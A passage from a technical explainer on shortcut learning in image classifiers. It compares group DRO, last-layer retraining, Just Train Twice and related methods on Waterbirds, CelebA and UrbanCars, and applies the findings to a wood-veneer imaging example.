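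Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need some images in which cue and label disagree. If all the oak is photographed under the yellowish lamp and all the beech under the bluish one, only two groups exist, and classifying by tint gives the right answer in both. Reweighting the groups therefore doesn't help, and no subset of the images can balance wood type against lamp. Group DRO needs the missing combinations in the training set, but last-layer retraining can use a small extra set, so the laboratory might only need to rephotograph some of the pieces with the lamps swapped.

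A developer can also edit a trained network without retraining it. They estimate the direction in the network's internal representation that separates images with the cue from images without it, then remove that component from the representation of every image. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can damage useful features that share the direction. For one cue, a bright reflection in images of skin lesions, even the best estimate of the direction had a similarity of only 0.617 to the actual effect of adding a reflection, where 1 would be a perfect match.

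They therefore apply the correction only in certain cases, for example when a detector finds the cue. This works better for an occasional reflection than for a lamp's tint, which is present in every image.

### Finding the groups without labels

If nobody recorded the cue, a model's mistakes may reveal it. The Just Train Twice method trains a first network briefly, collects the training images it gets wrong, and gives them much more weight when training a second network. The first network is expected to learn the easy cue, so its errors should mostly be images in which the cue and label disagree.

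Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out when this holds. Let $\rho$ be the share of images in which the cue agrees with the label, and $\epsilon$ the share in which the first network's answer departs from the cue. The share of conflicting images among the errors is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

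With $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, conflicting images make up about 72% of the first network's errors but only 5% of the data. If the network followed the cue only half the time, they would make up 5% of its errors. If the cue always agrees with the label, there are no conflicting images to find.

Mislabelled images also end up among the errors. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) counts each error 100 times for most datasets, so a few wrong labels could do considerable harm.

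Garg and colleagues' own method repeatedly sorts images into easy and hard branches according to whether the network classifies them correctly. The hard branches collected 82% of the landbirds on water, but only 47% of the benign skin lesions without a coloured patch, where the patches were the cue. The groups were thus much harder to find when the cue came from the recording.

The table compares accuracy on the worst group. The figures for DISC, a method that doesn't use cue labels, come from *SAGE* (2026), and all others come from Kirichenko and colleagues.

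| Method | Cue labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | for training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | for a small balanced set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| DISC | none | 88.7% | not reported |

Differences of a point or two mean little, since *SAGE* reports 89.9% for group DRO on Waterbirds and Garg and colleagues report 90.7%. On a third image dataset, MetaShift, *SAGE* reports 73.5% for DISC, which does not use cue labels, and 72.8% for last-layer retraining, which does. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also reports that a method without cue labels is competitive with last-layer retraining. Methods without cue labels have therefore come close to methods that use them on these benchmarks.

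But many comparisons use cue labels to choose the final model, which a developer who doesn't know the cue cannot do. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the version of each method with the highest accuracy on the worst group, even for methods that train without cue labels. For one method, *Peel, Don't Whack* reports both the version at the end of training and the version chosen using labelled validation images, which gives a more realistic picture of how the method would perform without those labels.

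The usual benchmarks also provide little evidence about lighting and cameras, because the cues they test are backgrounds and people's gender. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) is closer to the problem because it uses simulated acquisition noise as a cue in images of the eye.

### Large pretrained models

Even models trained on billions of varied images may need these methods, because they can still rely on unintended cues. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) identifies one such cue, a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle of many ImageNet pictures of cartons. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. Large pretrained models lost much less, typically 3 to 8 points.

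Adding a watermark to pictures of cartons raised the accuracy of three versions of CLIP by 12 to 16 percentage points, even though the models were used without any training on ImageNet. Pictures of cartons also often have watermarks in LAION, the web collection used to train two of the three. Training on a larger collection doesn't remove a cue if the cue is linked to the same object across the web.

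These models date from 2023 or earlier, but other models share the weakness. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested 18 CLIP variants and describes such models as still vulnerable to links between objects and backgrounds. Many pretrained encoders also keep the camera traces that Ramos and colleagues measured. Stojnić and colleagues note that these traces can help even encoders trained on images alone, by making it easier to match two views of the same picture.

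Training on generated images doesn't avoid the problem either. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on generated images that all had the same high-quality compression. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs, perhaps because the image generator had learned to reproduce the traces that compression and resizing leave.

### Does suppressing one cue strengthen another?

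Most benchmarks contain one deliberate cue, whereas real collections often have several. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset with two such cues. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also has an urban or country background and an object from one of those settings, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and object each match the car 95% of the time, independently. According to *GRIT* (2025), only 10 of the 4,000 training images in each class have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

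The table shows accuracy on the usual mixture of images and how many percentage points it drops when the background, the object or both don't match the car.

| Training | Usual mixture | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
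| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Just Train Twice, errors after one pass | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, errors after two passes | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Labelling only the background made the network fail more often when the object was misleading, and labelling only the object made it fail more often when the background was misleading. Just Train Twice had the same problem because an ordinary network learns the cues at different times, so its errors from one stage reveal mainly one cue. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, they matched both about equally often.

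Li and colleagues interpret the larger drops as greater reliance on the remaining cue, but part of the increase may come from how they measure reliance. Suppose the car adds 2 points to the score for the right answer, while background and object each add 3 if they match and subtract 3 if they don't. With only the object mismatched, the score is $2+3-3=2$ and the answer is right. If training removes the background's influence, the score is $2-3=-1$ and the answer is wrong, although the object has no more influence than before. Kirichenko and colleagues found that scores on Waterbirds add up in roughly this way. Under either interpretation, correcting one cue can lead the network to make more errors when the other is mismatched.

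Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of edited image, such as images with swapped backgrounds. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a test image shows and weights the layers' predictions accordingly. The method needs no cue labels for individual images, but it needs a suitable edit for every known cue, and such an edit is hard to make when the cue is the position of a lamp.

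The team also reports side effects on ImageNet, some of them very small. Training with altered backgrounds increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the difference is three images.

Stojnić and colleagues trained an adversarial layer only on compression settings, but it weakened other traces of the camera too. They say this contradicts Li and colleagues' result, and suggest that networks rely on a broad class of fine pixel traces rather than on each trace separately.

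Differences between the cues could explain much of the conflict. A cow and a forest road have few visual features in common, so a network can ignore one and still recognise the other. Compression, resizing and the camera's sensor all alter fine detail, so a network that becomes less sensitive to fine detail also becomes less able to detect all three. The overlap is only partial, since blur alone did little to reduce reliance on camera cues.

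The remaining cues also differed in strength. In UrbanCars, the untreated cue still predicted 95% of the labels, and training rewarded the network for using it. In ImageNet, compression is naturally only very weakly linked to class, and the adversarial layer learned without any class labels, so nothing rewarded it for replacing one trace with another. The tests also differed, because Stojnić and colleagues measured each trace separately, without a second cue deliberately supporting the right answer.

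On unusual versions of ImageNet pictures, such as sketches, the added layer helped the most sensitive encoders most but sometimes hurt less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2.

In the veneer laboratory, the table and the tint of the wood are separate enough to resemble the cues in UrbanCars. If the developer randomises the table but the tint still differs between oak and beech, the classifier can use the tint. Blur and compression are more like the camera traces, so a remedy for one might also weaken the other.
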